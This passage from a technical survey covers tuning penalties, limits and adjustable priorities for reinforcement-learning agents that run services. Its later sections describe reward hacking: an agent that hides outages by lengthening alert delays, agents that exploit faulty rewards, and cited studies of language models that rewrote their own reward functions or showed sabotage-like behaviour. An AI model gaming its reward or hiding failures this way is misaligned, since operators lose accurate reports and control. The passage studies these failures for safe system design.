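| Adaptive, full design, small steps | 11.0, 4.9 | 2.0 | 5.6% | 38% |
| Adaptive, full design, larger steps | 28.8, 15.8 | 1.8 | 6.3% | 47% |
| Adaptive penalties alone | 37.8, 24.1 | 1.5 | 7.1% | 58% |

The effective ratios include the bonus of 1 for finishing a task on time. The full design also gives the agent extra information about risk and blocks edge servers that would miss the deadline, but nearly twice as many critical tasks ran late under it as under the fixed penalties. All three adaptive versions still had a lower SLA cost than a single penalty for both classes.

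The operator's priorities affect this design only through the penalties' starting values. Each penalty then grows by the total amount by which its class has missed its target, so the original 5:1 ratio matters less as training continues. Golla and colleagues had to choose the starting values, the 200-task window and the step sizes because the published description omits them. Other choices would change the numbers, but no step size would make the two targets compatible.

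Another agent had a reachable target, which was to keep late critical tasks at or below 2.1%, the rate of the best possible policy, while the analytics penalty stayed at 2. The critical penalty rose from 10 to 13.7, which gives an effective ratio of 4.9, close to what the operator wanted. The agent ended 10% above the lowest possible SLA cost, compared with 11% for the fixed weights, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Only one of ten training runs met the target, and the average critical miss rate was 2.6%.

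The penalty rose too slowly to have more effect. In the second half of training, 2.9% of critical tasks were late, so each update added only 0.008 to the penalty. At that rate, the whole run of about 98 updates would have added less than 0.8. Golla and colleagues could have used a larger step size, but they chose this one because it gave the lowest SLA cost in preliminary runs. In their largest system, the constrained agent was 68% above the optimum and never met both of its targets.

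A designer should therefore check that the targets are compatible before training, ideally on a model small enough to solve exactly. Some systems cap the multiplier, which stops it from growing indefinitely but doesn't restore the operator's priorities.

### What an average limit allows

A limit on average downtime permits rare disasters, just as a fixed penalty per minute does. A limit of 0.1% over a year, for example, allows a single outage of almost nine hours.

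Designers can limit bad outcomes instead of the average. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the disruption so far to what the agent observes and penalises every run that goes over its budget. Depending on the form of the penalty, this is equivalent to limiting either the probability of going over budget or CVaR. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also adds a running total to what the agent observes. Its example is a driver who wants the most pleasant route across a country on a fixed toll budget, where the agent has to know how much money is left as well as which city it is in.

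The agent may also break the limit while it learns. In the server example, it did so in each of the first four rounds, because the penalty rises only after disruption has occurred. Real agents respond even later, since they need time to learn a new policy after the penalty changes. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' simulations, the policy switched about 8,000 training runs after the multiplier had passed the level that warranted the switch, and the multiplier kept growing meanwhile. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes much of the instability of such methods to these kinds of delays and overshoots. It adds a second penalty, based on the square of the current violation, which takes effect immediately and damps the swings.

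A further difficulty is that training normally ends with one saved policy. In the server example, this would be a policy that runs one spare server and breaks the limit every day if training stopped after round 4, or one that always runs two if it stopped after round 5. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train an agent that takes the multiplier as an input, and keep updating the multiplier while the agent is in service. The multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind its target. In a simulation where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 test runs met every requirement over 200,000 steps.

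*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a self-adjusting penalty with a program that overrides unsafe actions. Its agents decide how long to wait between control signals to a simulated machine. The penalty had a violation budget of 1%, but the pendulum agent committed violations 8% of the time in its best saved version and 43% in its final version. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the figures were 35% and 59%. There were no violations with the override, which prevents them by design. On a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the penalty almost eliminated violations in the best version, but the agent had to send signals about twice as often as with the override.

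Some network systems combine the two approaches. In *Optimizing Resource Fragmentation in Virtual Network Function Placement Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed, Avgeris and colleagues (2024) train an agent to decide which servers should run the parts of a network service. Training adjusts a multiplier for each constraint, such as a server's capacity or the longest acceptable delay. A separate program then checks the agent's placements and corrects minor mistakes.

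### A floor on availability

The second controller in TOLERANCE, Hammar and Stadler's intrusion-tolerant system, uses a limit instead of a penalty. It decides each minute whether to add a replica, and keeps the average number of replicas as low as possible while keeping the service available for at least a set share of the time.

Hammar and Stadler prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy for this controller is a random mixture of two simple rules, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. One rule might add a replica when at most three are healthy, and the other when at most four are. The controller then always adds a replica when three or fewer are healthy, never adds one when five or more are, and adds one with a fixed probability when four are. With the right probability, the controller can meet the floor exactly without running more replicas than it needs. The most important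 condition is that some policy can reach the floor.

Linear programming, a standard method, finds this controller's best policy directly, without trial and error. It works because the average number of replicas and the availability are both weighted sums of the same unknowns, which are the shares of time that the system spends in each state while taking each action. Solving for the policy took under two minutes for systems of up to 2,048 machines. The controller never has to let availability fall below the floor in order to learn, but it needs an accurate model of how often replicas fail and recover.

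The floor is still an average, but TOLERANCE also has rules that apply every minute. For example, some versions schedule restarts so that an undetected intruder can't stay indefinitely. The software must also limit how many replicas restart at once.

### Putting disruption first

An operator who cannot choose a penalty weight or a limit for disruption may want as little of it as possible. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train agents with a strict ranking of goals. The agent finds the policies that do best on the first goal, and among those picks the one that does best on the second.

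Taken literally, this rule would make the agent in the server example add a third spare server if that lowered disruption from 0.5 to 0.4 requests per thousand, and keep adding servers as long as each one helped at all. Price would matter only when choosing between policies with equal disruption. Skalse and colleagues therefore include a tolerance for small differences. With a tolerance of 0.2 requests per thousand, the agent would treat two spare servers as equal to three on disruption, and would choose two because they are cheaper.

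The tolerance brings the method closer to a constrained objective. One family of their algorithms first finds the best achievable score on the first goal, then maximises the second while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the first within the tolerance of that score. The operator has to decide how much disruption is too little to matter, but doesn't have to know in advance what level of safety is possible. This avoids the incompatible targets in the offloading study.

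Skalse and colleagues tested several such agents against methods with explicit limits, running each ten times. On a grid with a goal and some unsafe squares, where a random push sometimes moved the agent, one of their agents was the safest but never earned any reward. Two others were about as safe as the better methods with limits and earned the most reward. In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, the car collided about as often under every method as it did when driven at random, though the agents still got better at reaching their destination. They call this failing gracefully, because an agent that can't improve on its first goal turns to its second. An operator who ranked safety first might prefer the agent to stop and ask for help.

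A ranking takes effect only once the agent has learned it, so these methods don't guarantee safety during training either. One family of algorithms is also proven to reach the right policy only if the tolerance is less than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which a designer usually can't know beforehand.

### Rejecting single actions

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines a limit on the average with a check on every action. Its agent repairs an application made of many small programs (services) that depend on one another. The agent can choose a repair, pass the incident to an engineer, wait for more evidence or do nothing. It earns 1 point for resolving an incident and loses points for a failed repair. A Lagrange multiplier pushes the rate of false repairs, which are those that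 fail or make things worse, towards a limit of 10%.

Before the agent carries out a repair, it estimates three risks:

- The *blast radius* is the share of services that the repair is likely to disturb.
- *Irreversibility* is higher when an attempt to undo the repair is likely to fail or take too long.
- *Uncertainty* is the amount by which five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome.

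A filter rejects the repair if any of these measures exceeds its threshold. Two repairs with the same chance of success can differ greatly on these measures. Restarting a database and clearing a cache might each work 70% of the time, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and the cache clearance only 0.10. The agent uses records of similar incidents to rank the remaining repairs by expected success, and carries out the best one only if that looks better than calling an engineer. It calls engineers less readily the more incidents they already have.

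Dai and colleagues tested the agent on a ticket-booking application with 41 services, into which they injected 11 types of fault. The agent learned from 8,320 recorded decisions, because trying out repairs on a live service could cause outages. The main results were:

| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Passed to an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
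| Multiplier with one overall cost | 77.1% | 14.2% | 22.1% |
| Three risks merged into one score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| No risk filter | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |

Part of the improvement comes from the engineers, because an incident that an engineer resolves counts as a success and the full system called an engineer far more often than the version without a filter. Dai and colleagues therefore adjusted several methods so that each passed about 34% of incidents to engineers. The full system still had fewer false repairs than the agent with one overall cost (11.4% against 14.5%). They left the version without a filter out of this comparison, so the filter's own contribution remains unclear.

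The full system also exceeded its limits on false repairs, with a false repair rate of 11.2% against a limit of 10%, and 7.8% against a tighter limit of 5%. Dai and colleagues say their argument for the limit is not a formal guarantee, because nobody can verify that the recorded incidents cover everything the agent will meet. An operator who needs a rate of at most 5% would have to set a lower limit and measure the result.

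In one incident, a network fault cut off part of the payment service, and the most highly rated repair was to restart it. A restart could have corrupted payments in progress and spread the failure to six other services. The agent estimated a blast radius of 0.52, an irreversibility of 0.59 and an uncertainty of 0.38. The filter rejected the restart because its irreversibility exceeded the threshold of 0.55. The agent instead drained the service's connections, which had risks of 0.21, 0.12 and 0.31, and the incident was over in 52 seconds. A filter that compared the average of the restart's three risks, about 0.50, with 0.55 would have allowed the restart.

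The margin was small, though. If the estimate of irreversibility had been 0.54, the restart would have passed. The filter relies on estimates that come from past incidents and from a map of the services that may be out of date. When Dai and colleagues gave the agent a random diagnosis for 10% of incidents, false repairs rose to 12.8%, and at 30% they reached 15.1%. Even at 30%, the agent made fewer false repairs than the fixed runbook did with correct diagnoses. A per-action filter also doesn't keep a running total, so many small repairs can each pass the check and together cause more disruption than the operator would accept.

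Some checks need no learned estimate of risk, such as the software network engineers have long used to calculate whether a configuration change would cut off part of a network. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) recommend placing such checks where an agent can't bypass them, together with approvals, trials on a small part of the system and automatic reversal. Their survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change a live system.

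## How operators can change the trade-off after training

Penalty weights shape an agent's policy during training, but the finished policy usually doesn't use them. Suppose an online shop runs an agent trained with an outage penalty of 100, and the owner wants more caution during a holiday sale. Raising the penalty to 300 in the reward file has no effect unless the agent is retrained, because the running agent picks actions from what it observes. Retraining takes time, and the result can be worse on the very outcome the operator cares about, as happened when Bates and colleagues added a disaster penalty.

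Some agents can use new weights without retraining. Hammar and Li's planner estimates the cost of each choice at every step, so a new weight takes effect at the next decision. Autopilot applies its weights each time it scores the possible limits for a job. If an agent restarts servers above a single threshold, the operator can calculate the new threshold and set it. An agent whose policy is a neural network needs another method. The designer can train several policies and let the operator switch between them, train one policy that takes the weights as an input, or adjust the network's action probabilities while it runs.

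### Switching between trained policies

The simplest method is to train agents with different penalty weights, measure what each one does, and give the operator the list. Suppose a designer has three policies, each of which gives the same result every day:

| Policy | Minutes of disruption per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $20 |
| B | 6 | $50 |
| C | 1 | $60 |

None of the three policies beats another on both counts, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. An operator who wants a policy with six minutes of disruption can pick B from the list.

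The operator could never have reached B by adjusting a penalty weight. With a weight of w dollars per minute, the daily totals are 20 + 10w for A, 50 + 6w for B and 60 + w for C. A and C tie when w is about 4.4, where each totals about $64 and B totals about $77. B has a lower total than C only if w is below 2, and a lower total than A only if w is above 7.5, so B never has the lowest total.

The trade-off therefore changes in a single step as the operator raises the penalty weight. Raising it from 1 to 4 has no effect. Just past 4.4, disruption falls from ten minutes to one and the cost triples. Raising the weight further changes nothing.

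Operators can fill the gap by running A on five days out of nine and C on the other four, which averages six minutes of disruption for about $38 a day, $12 less than B. No weight selects B because a weighted sum can pick out only policies that no mixture of the others beats. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that this restriction applies to any weighted sum. If B cost $35, it would be the best choice for every weight between 3.75 and 5. The mixture still has ten-minute days, so an operator who has promised customers no more than six minutes on any day needs B, and has to choose it by name or train with an explicit limit.

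The designer can also use the ties between policies to choose which weights to train at. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) do this for a simulated truck in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*. If an undiscovered policy would improve on the current set, the improvement is largest at one of the weights where the best policy changes, which they call corner weights. In the example, a designer who has A and C trains next at 4.4. If no policy found there totals less than $64, the search is over. If B cost $35, it would total about $62 at that weight, so the designer would add it and then try the two new ties, at 3.75 and 5.

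The advantage of a set of policies is that engineers can test each one before anyone relies on it. The drawback is that they have to train and store them all. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with collections of up to 200 networks and notes that such collections grow quickly with the number of objectives. Two networks may be enough for a service that needs only a normal setting and a cautious one.

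### One policy that takes the weights as an input

The alternative is to train a single network for all the weights. At the start of each training episode, the software draws a random set of weights that add up to one. The network receives these weights together with its usual observations, and the software uses the same weights to combine the rewards. A second network estimates the future reward for each objective separately. Over many episodes, the agent can learn to respond to the same alerts by restarting when the outage weight is 0.8 and by waiting when it is 0.2. After training, the operator enters the weights and can change them during an incident.

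This procedure doesn't guarantee that the agent will respond to the setting. De las Heras Molins and colleagues call the degree of response *controllability* and measure it with Spearman's rank correlation. For each objective, they rank the settings by weight and by the reward the agent earned on that objective, then compare the two orders. If outage weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 lead to nine, seven, four and two outages, the orders match and the coefficient is 1. A coefficient of 0 means that the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means that a higher weight always led to a lower reward.

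They trained 30 agents per method on each of three video games, picked the best, and ran it at 30 evenly spaced weight settings:

| Game | Objective | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Combinations | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| Team battle game | Gaining experience | 0.74 |
| Team battle game | Avoiding death | 0.52 |
| Team battle game | Towers | 0.06 |
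| Snake | Avoiding death | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating the remains of dead snakes | −0.66 |

In Tetris, adjusting each of the three weights had the intended effect. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also shifted the weight halfway through a game from dropping pieces and making combinations to rotation alone, and after a short lag the agent began to rotate pieces much more often. In the battle game, changing the tower weight had almost no effect. In Snake, raising the weight on eating remains led the agent to earn less reward from eating them.

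The researchers suspect the design of that reward is the cause. Another possible reason is that the weights add up to one, so raising any of them lowers the rest. A snake with a low weight on staying alive may die before it has eaten much. Similarly, if an operator raised a server agent's weight on answering requests, its weight on avoiding crashes would fall, and the service could crash and stop answering requests.

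The usual scores for this kind of agent don't reveal such faults. The most common one, hypervolume, measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the agent's results cover. In two of the three games, an ordinary PPO agent that received no weights had a higher hypervolume than the adjustable one. An operator should therefore ask for the rank correlation on each objective. Rank correlation measures only the order of the results, so a weight that cuts outages by just 1% between its lowest and highest settings could still score a perfect 1.

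Ambadkar and colleagues offer two explanations for why these policies ignore their weights. The first is that the learning signals cancel. Suppose an action turns out three points better than expected for reliability and three points worse for cost. With equal weights the sum is zero, so the network learns nothing from the event, even though the information would be useful for an operator who cares more about reliability. In their tests, summing the signals early removed 60% to 65% of their combined size. The second explanation is that the network settles on one safe average behaviour for every setting.

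Their remedy modifies PPO by applying its limit on the size of policy updates to each objective separately, before multiplying by the weights. It also adds a penalty when two neighbouring weight settings lead to action probabilities that differ by much more or much less than the settings do. The resulting single network had a higher hypervolume than earlier methods on standard movement-control tasks. This suggests a wider choice of behaviours, but hypervolume doesn't measure whether the operator gets the behaviour they asked for.

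Pathare and colleagues applied an adjustable policy to a more practical task, driving a truck on a simulated motorway. The policy chooses the truck's speed, following distance and lane, and its three objectives are safety, energy and the driver's time, all priced in euros. A haulier facing higher electricity prices could raise the energy weight without retraining the policy. The researchers tested it at 500 weight settings, with five trips at each. In medium and heavy traffic, the collision-free results covered a broad range of trade-offs between energy and time.

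On an empty road, the frontier had no policies between crawling and driving fast enough to arrive in time. A truck that is too slow to arrive in time incurs the driver's cost for the whole period, whatever its exact speed, so only the most economical of the slow policies stays on the frontier. An operator adjusting the weights there would see a jump like the one between A and C.

Pathare and colleagues excluded every policy that had a collision from the frontier, because a truck that crashes early uses little energy and little of the driver's time. They also added a filter that blocks lane changes when the gaps are too small. The filter applies at every weight setting, so lowering the safety weight doesn't disable it. When they removed the filter, fewer collision-free policies remained. A cloud operator could similarly enforce a minimum number of running servers and use the weights to adjust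 the other trade-offs.

### Adjusting the action probabilities while the agent runs

Both of these methods require the designer to plan for adjustment before training. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, adjust an agent that already exists. The researchers work at Kitware, an American software company. They leave the trained network alone and mix its action probabilities with those of a second policy that represents the operator's priority:

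π(a) = (1 − α) · π_trained(a) + α · π_priority(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of taking action a, and the operator sets α between 0 and 1. If the trained policy restores the database server 10% of the time and the priority policy restores it 70% of the time, the agent restores it 40% of the time at α = 0.5 and 55% at α = 0.75.

The priority policy needs no training. It scores every available action by how much that action would advance the chosen goal on the current step, and gives higher probabilities to actions with better scores. However, the operator has to write the scoring rule, and so needs to know which servers matter for which goal.

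Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method in a modified version of CAGE Challenge 2, whose reward penalises lost machines, restores and successful attacks. They added authentication, database and front-end servers but deliberately left them out of the reward, so the agent had no incentive to protect them until the operator asked for it. The operator could prioritise confidentiality (authentication and database servers), integrity (authentication and front-end servers) or availability (all three types). The networks had 16, 31, 46 or 61 hosts, with 3 to 12 of these critical servers.

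For comparison, they trained other agents with a bonus in the reward for each action that served the priority. They also built an adaptive version of the mixture, which sets α to 1 while a relevant critical server is under attack and to 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for availability against an attacker that goes after the critical servers. The reward covers only the rest of the network, and zero is the best possible:

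| Defender | Approved actions, 16 hosts | Reward, 16 hosts | Approved actions, 61 hosts | Reward, 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 0% | −3,199 | 0% | −9,248 |
| Trained policy alone (α = 0) | 0% | −588 | 0% | −2,358 |
| Even mixture (α = 0.5) | 53% | −1,947 | 51% | −17,833 |
| Priority policy alone (α = 1) | 100% | −5,492 | 100% | −47,764 |
| Adaptive mixture | 52% | −1,842 | 52% | −17,074 |
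| Retrained with the larger bonus | 89% | −1,146 | 0% | −2,938 |

Mujtaba and colleagues' alignment score is the share of steps on which the agent chose an action that serves the priority. The score rose almost in proportion to α in networks of every size, but the reward did not fall in proportion. With confidentiality as the priority and 16 hosts, moving α from 0 to 0.5 lowered the reward from −588 to −991, and moving it from 0.5 to 1 lowered it to −3,648. The second move reduced the reward more than six times as much as the first, for about the same gain in alignment score.

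Mujtaba and colleagues place the bend in this curve at an α of about 0.75 to 0.79 when the attacker targets the critical servers. Beyond that point the reward falls steeply. The curve is flatter against an attacker that ignores those servers, and an even mixture lowered the reward only from −729 to −804. They write that the bend comes at a higher α for this attacker, but the values they give, 0.65 to 0.77, are slightly lower. Whichever is correct, an operator can't assume that the bend found for one kind of attack will hold for another.

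In the largest network, with availability as the priority, even the half-and-half mixture scored far worse on the rest of the network than a defender that only watched. The priority policy alone scored about five times as badly as that defender. An operator might accept this if only the critical servers matter, but otherwise the setting loses most of what the agent learned to do.

#### Retraining against mixing

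In the smallest network, retraining worked better than mixing. The agents with the larger bonus took approved actions 89% of the time and lost only about a fifth as much reward as the priority policy alone. They could learn to pursue both goals together, whereas the priority policy looks one step ahead and takes no account of the rest of the network. In larger networks, however, the retrained agents stopped following the priority:

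| Hosts | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| 31 | 72% | 89% | 87% |
| 46 | 55% | 74% | 6% |
| 61 | 6% | 21% | 0% |

Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too rare or too diluted to learn from, because the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. The weight in the reward stayed the same throughout, so the collapse is a failure of learning and is little evidence about the priorities set by the reward. They increased the training time with the size of the network but kept the other training settings, and a larger bonus or a better-tuned algorithm might have delayed the collapse. Mixing avoids the problem because the priority doesn't have to be learned.

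#### What the adaptive version added

Switching α automatically raised the share of approved actions only slightly, from about 51% with an even mixture to about 52%. The rule reacts only after an attack has affected a critical server, and the defender sees this one step later. Until then, the defender follows the trained policy, which doesn't protect that server at all. Mujtaba and colleagues propose a rule that raises α at the first signs of an intrusion.

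The index of damage to the critical servers gives a somewhat better picture. With availability as the priority and 16 hosts, the index was 0.61 for the trained policy, 0.15 for the even mixture and 0.08 for the adaptive version. For confidentiality and integrity, the adaptive version and the even mixture were nearly equal. Against attackers that took a direct route to the critical servers, the adaptive version had less damage than the even mixture and lost 11% to 17% less reward.

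The alignment score and the damage index can disagree. In the network of 61 hosts, the priority policy for integrity chose approved actions on every step, yet the damage index was 0.61, the same as with no priority. The index gives most of its weight to confidentiality. Neither measure counts minutes of downtime. Restoring a server interrupts its users for a step, and a restore can be an approved action under the availability goal. An agent could therefore earn a high alignment score while taking one critical server after another out of service. To know how α affects users, an operator has to measure the outages directly.

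### Agents that read their priorities as text

A language model can run a service without any training on the reward, and its operator can change its priorities by editing text. Every 30 seconds, Su and colleagues' autoscaler SAIR gives a language model the current state of the system and up to 15 past decisions with their rewards, and the model proposes a change. The model's instructions state that the primary goal is to keep the slowest 1% of responses within the agreed limit and the secondary goal is to minimise cost. The program that scores past decisions expresses the same priorities as weights of 0.7 on response time and 0.3 on cost.

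Su and colleagues tested different weights for scoring the examples. With equal weights, the response time of the slowest 1% of requests rose by 3.7%. With weights that favoured cost, it rose by 27%, from 902 to 1,149 milliseconds. The written goals still put response time first, so the scored examples evidently influenced the model strongly. Removing the examples raised the response time by only 17%, which suggests that examples scored with the wrong weights can be worse than no examples. These are averages over three runs for one application, and Su and colleagues did not test different wordings of the goals.

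An operator who edits only one of the two places leaves the model with conflicting guidance. Examples scored under the old weights also stay in the memory unless someone rescores them. SAIR keeps only decisions with a positive reward, so changing the weights affects which experiences it stores as well as how it scores them. The written goals rank response time ("primary") above cost ("secondary") but give no exchange rate between them, such as how much to spend on servers to save one millisecond.

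A separate program limits what the model can do, regardless of the priorities in the text. It lets the model add or remove at most two replicas per decision, keeps each stage between one and eight replicas, and makes the model wait two minutes between reductions. A careless edit to the priorities can therefore make the service slow or expensive, but it can't remove a stage's last replica.

Language models can also adjust the weights of other agents. In the network defence that Jamshidi and colleagues built, one model looks for recurring problems in summaries of recent traffic, and a second uses that diagnosis to propose an edit to a weight, ban or threshold within preset ranges. A third designs attacks to test the edit, and a fourth approves or rejects it. Ordinary code then runs the old and new settings against the same simulated attacks. It blocks the edit if detection gets noticeably worse,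 delays or the controller's backlog grow too much, or the edit breaks a fixed safety rule.

The models proposed 25 edits, of which 11 passed the checks and 14 failed. Seven of the rejected edits broke a safety rule and would have put an unsafe setting into service without the checks. On average, the 14 rejected edits would have added 2.1 milliseconds to the slowest responses, compared with 0.1 for the accepted ones.

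The checks work better for bans than for weights, because the agents learn from a new weight only later, on the live system. Unless the agents also train during the test, a harmful weight could pass because it hasn't changed their behaviour yet.

### Testing, permission and records

Before changing a setting, an operator can simulate the agent at the old value, the new value and several values on either side. Testing the neighbouring values can reveal jumps like the one at 4.4, where a small error in the weight produces a completely different service. Using the same simulated faults and traffic for every run, as Jamshidi and colleagues do, keeps chance differences out of the comparison. The results to compare are minutes of downtime, cost and the worst days, not the total reward. If the policy learns while in service, the simulation has to include enough training for the new weight to take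 effect.

Who may change the setting can depend on how much testing it has had. An engineer on duty at night could switch between settings that the team has already tested, such as "normal" and "holiday sale", much as owners of jobs under Autopilot choose among fixed levels of tolerance. A new setting would need approval from whoever is responsible for the service's outages and its budget, since the change trades outages against spending. The agent should have no access to the setting. If a language model proposes changes, a person or a fixed program outside the model's control should decide whether they take effect.

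Jamshidi and colleagues record every proposal, including rejected ones, along with the supporting evidence, test results and decision. If a check fails or the language model is unavailable, the last approved settings stay in force. They also stop training on data collected under earlier settings, because actions in that data may now be forbidden or more heavily penalised. For the shop with the holiday sale, a useful record would include the old and new values, the reason for the change, who approved it, and the date on which the old value returns, since the shop may otherwise still be paying for the extra servers in March.

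## Disruption that the reward leaves out or measures badly

A penalty weight affects an agent only through events that the reward includes and a sensor detects. If the reward penalises each outage alert, an outage that triggers no alert carries no penalty. The agent can therefore lower its penalty either by preventing outages or by keeping outages from triggering alerts.

Suppose a service has ten outages a month, each of which triggers an alert. Spare servers carry a penalty of 40 and cut the outages to four. The agent also controls how long a failure must last before an alert goes out. Lengthening that delay carries a penalty of 5 and hides 70% of the outages. The agent's total penalty depends on the weight per alert:

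| Choice | Outages | Alerts | Total at a weight of 10 | Total at a weight of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Add spare servers | 4 | 4 | 80 | 440 |
| Lengthen the alert delay | 10 | 3 | 35 | 305 |
| Do both | 4 | 1.2 | 57 | 165 |

At a weight of 10, the agent hides most of the outages and doesn't prevent any. At 100, it both hides outages and adds servers to prevent others, because a heavier weight makes both actions more worthwhile. No weight leads it to add the servers without also changing the alerts. Hiding outages also reduces the benefit of preventing them, so the agent adds the servers only when the weight exceeds 22. If it couldn't control the alert delay, it would add them at any weight above 6.7.

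*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping causes of such behaviour. If the scoring is flawed, the designer has to change what earns reward, for example by counting failed requests instead of alerts. If the environment allows something unintended, the designer has to block it, in this case by removing the agent's control over the alert settings.

Another option is to track what switched the alerts off. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that avoid a rule by making it stop applying. Its method records whether the agent or an outside event caused this, and keeps that record for later steps. An agent would then be penalised for lengthening the alert delay, but not if the alert system broke by itself.

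The operator also has to notice the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real performance separately from the training reward. One of its examples is a drone that earns a reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. A separate battery log would reveal this, just as a log of failed requests would reveal the hidden outages.

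### What happens to the things a reward omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens to the things a reward leaves out as an agent gets better at maximising the rest. They model the world as a list of attributes that people value, with a limit on how much of everything is possible at once. The reward includes only some of these attributes.

They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If an attribute were above that minimum, the agent could give up a little of it to get more of something the reward includes.

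Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total value of 16. If the reward counts only the first two, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5, and an operator who judged the system by these early results would approve it. But the system keeps going until the first two are at about 7.1 and the others at zero, where the total is 14.1, less than at the start.

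A second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. Changing the world too much in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an attribute left out of the reward must be able to fall far enough. A hard floor, such as a minimum number of daily backups, can therefore limit the harm even if the reward doesn't include backups.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to have the agent hold constant every attribute that the reward omits, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. The second is for people to keep updating the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This works if the agent changes the world slowly enough for them to react and doesn't waste resources.

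Including everything people value in the reward doesn't guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which the reward can still lead to catastrophe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a step towards the goal can do severe damage. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 for finishing a job, but the next job takes 1,000 steps to arrive, while waiting at the last stage before completion earns 50 per step. Finishing jobs averages about 1 per step, so the agent waits forever.

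### Experiments with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one, which reflected what the designer wanted. In five cases, the true reward fell as the agents' neural networks grew larger:

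| Fault | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A wrong or missing measure | 4 | 3 |
| Right kind of measure, too small an area | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did the least damage, but nine hand-picked rewards are too few to establish a general rate. The one harmful set of weights penalised lane changes too little. Another set gave too little weight to smooth movement in the video game and seemed harmless as the networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer with such a reward, the true reward rose and then fell.

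In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward penalised long journeys, but the faulty one measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged the car, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, leaving its passengers stuck. This raised the average speed because the motorway traffic no longer had to make room. An agent rewarded for a low average response time on completed requests could similarly improve its score by refusing slow requests.

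These failures were hard to predict. In most cases, the faulty and true rewards tended to rise and fall together, so a designer who compared them on sample runs might have trusted the faulty one. In four of the five harmful cases, behaviour also changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Each of the detectors they highlight scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

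A bad result can also come from poor learning, as with the agents in *Q-Learning Lab* that went to the pit when it was worth only 5. When the researchers raised its value to 20, the pit became the best destination under the written reward, and the agents went there in all ten runs. Because the behaviour looks the same in both cases, a designer has to compare the agent's behaviour with the exact best policy to find the cause.

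More recent work finds similar problems in language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a well-known set of grid tasks as text that a model can play. Reinforcement learning didn't correct the failures on these tasks, and the researchers conclude that better exploration alone may not correct them either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which a model that learned to exploit its reward in coding tasks later showed sabotage-like behaviour in some other tests. Certain countermeasures reduced the effect.

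*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two other studies and rates their evidence on reward hacking as consistent but weak. In one, models trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on sometimes rewrote their own reward functions. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials and after artificial training, but further training didn't eliminate it. This gives operators a reason to prevent the agent from changing either its reward or the alert settings.

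### Penalising side effects in general

Nobody can list every disruption an agent might cause, so some researchers penalise *side effects* in general, meaning changes that the agent causes but its task doesn't require. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals.

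The designer supplies several of these other goals, each with its own reward function. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward it could expect for that goal after taking action a in state s. The reward for a step is then

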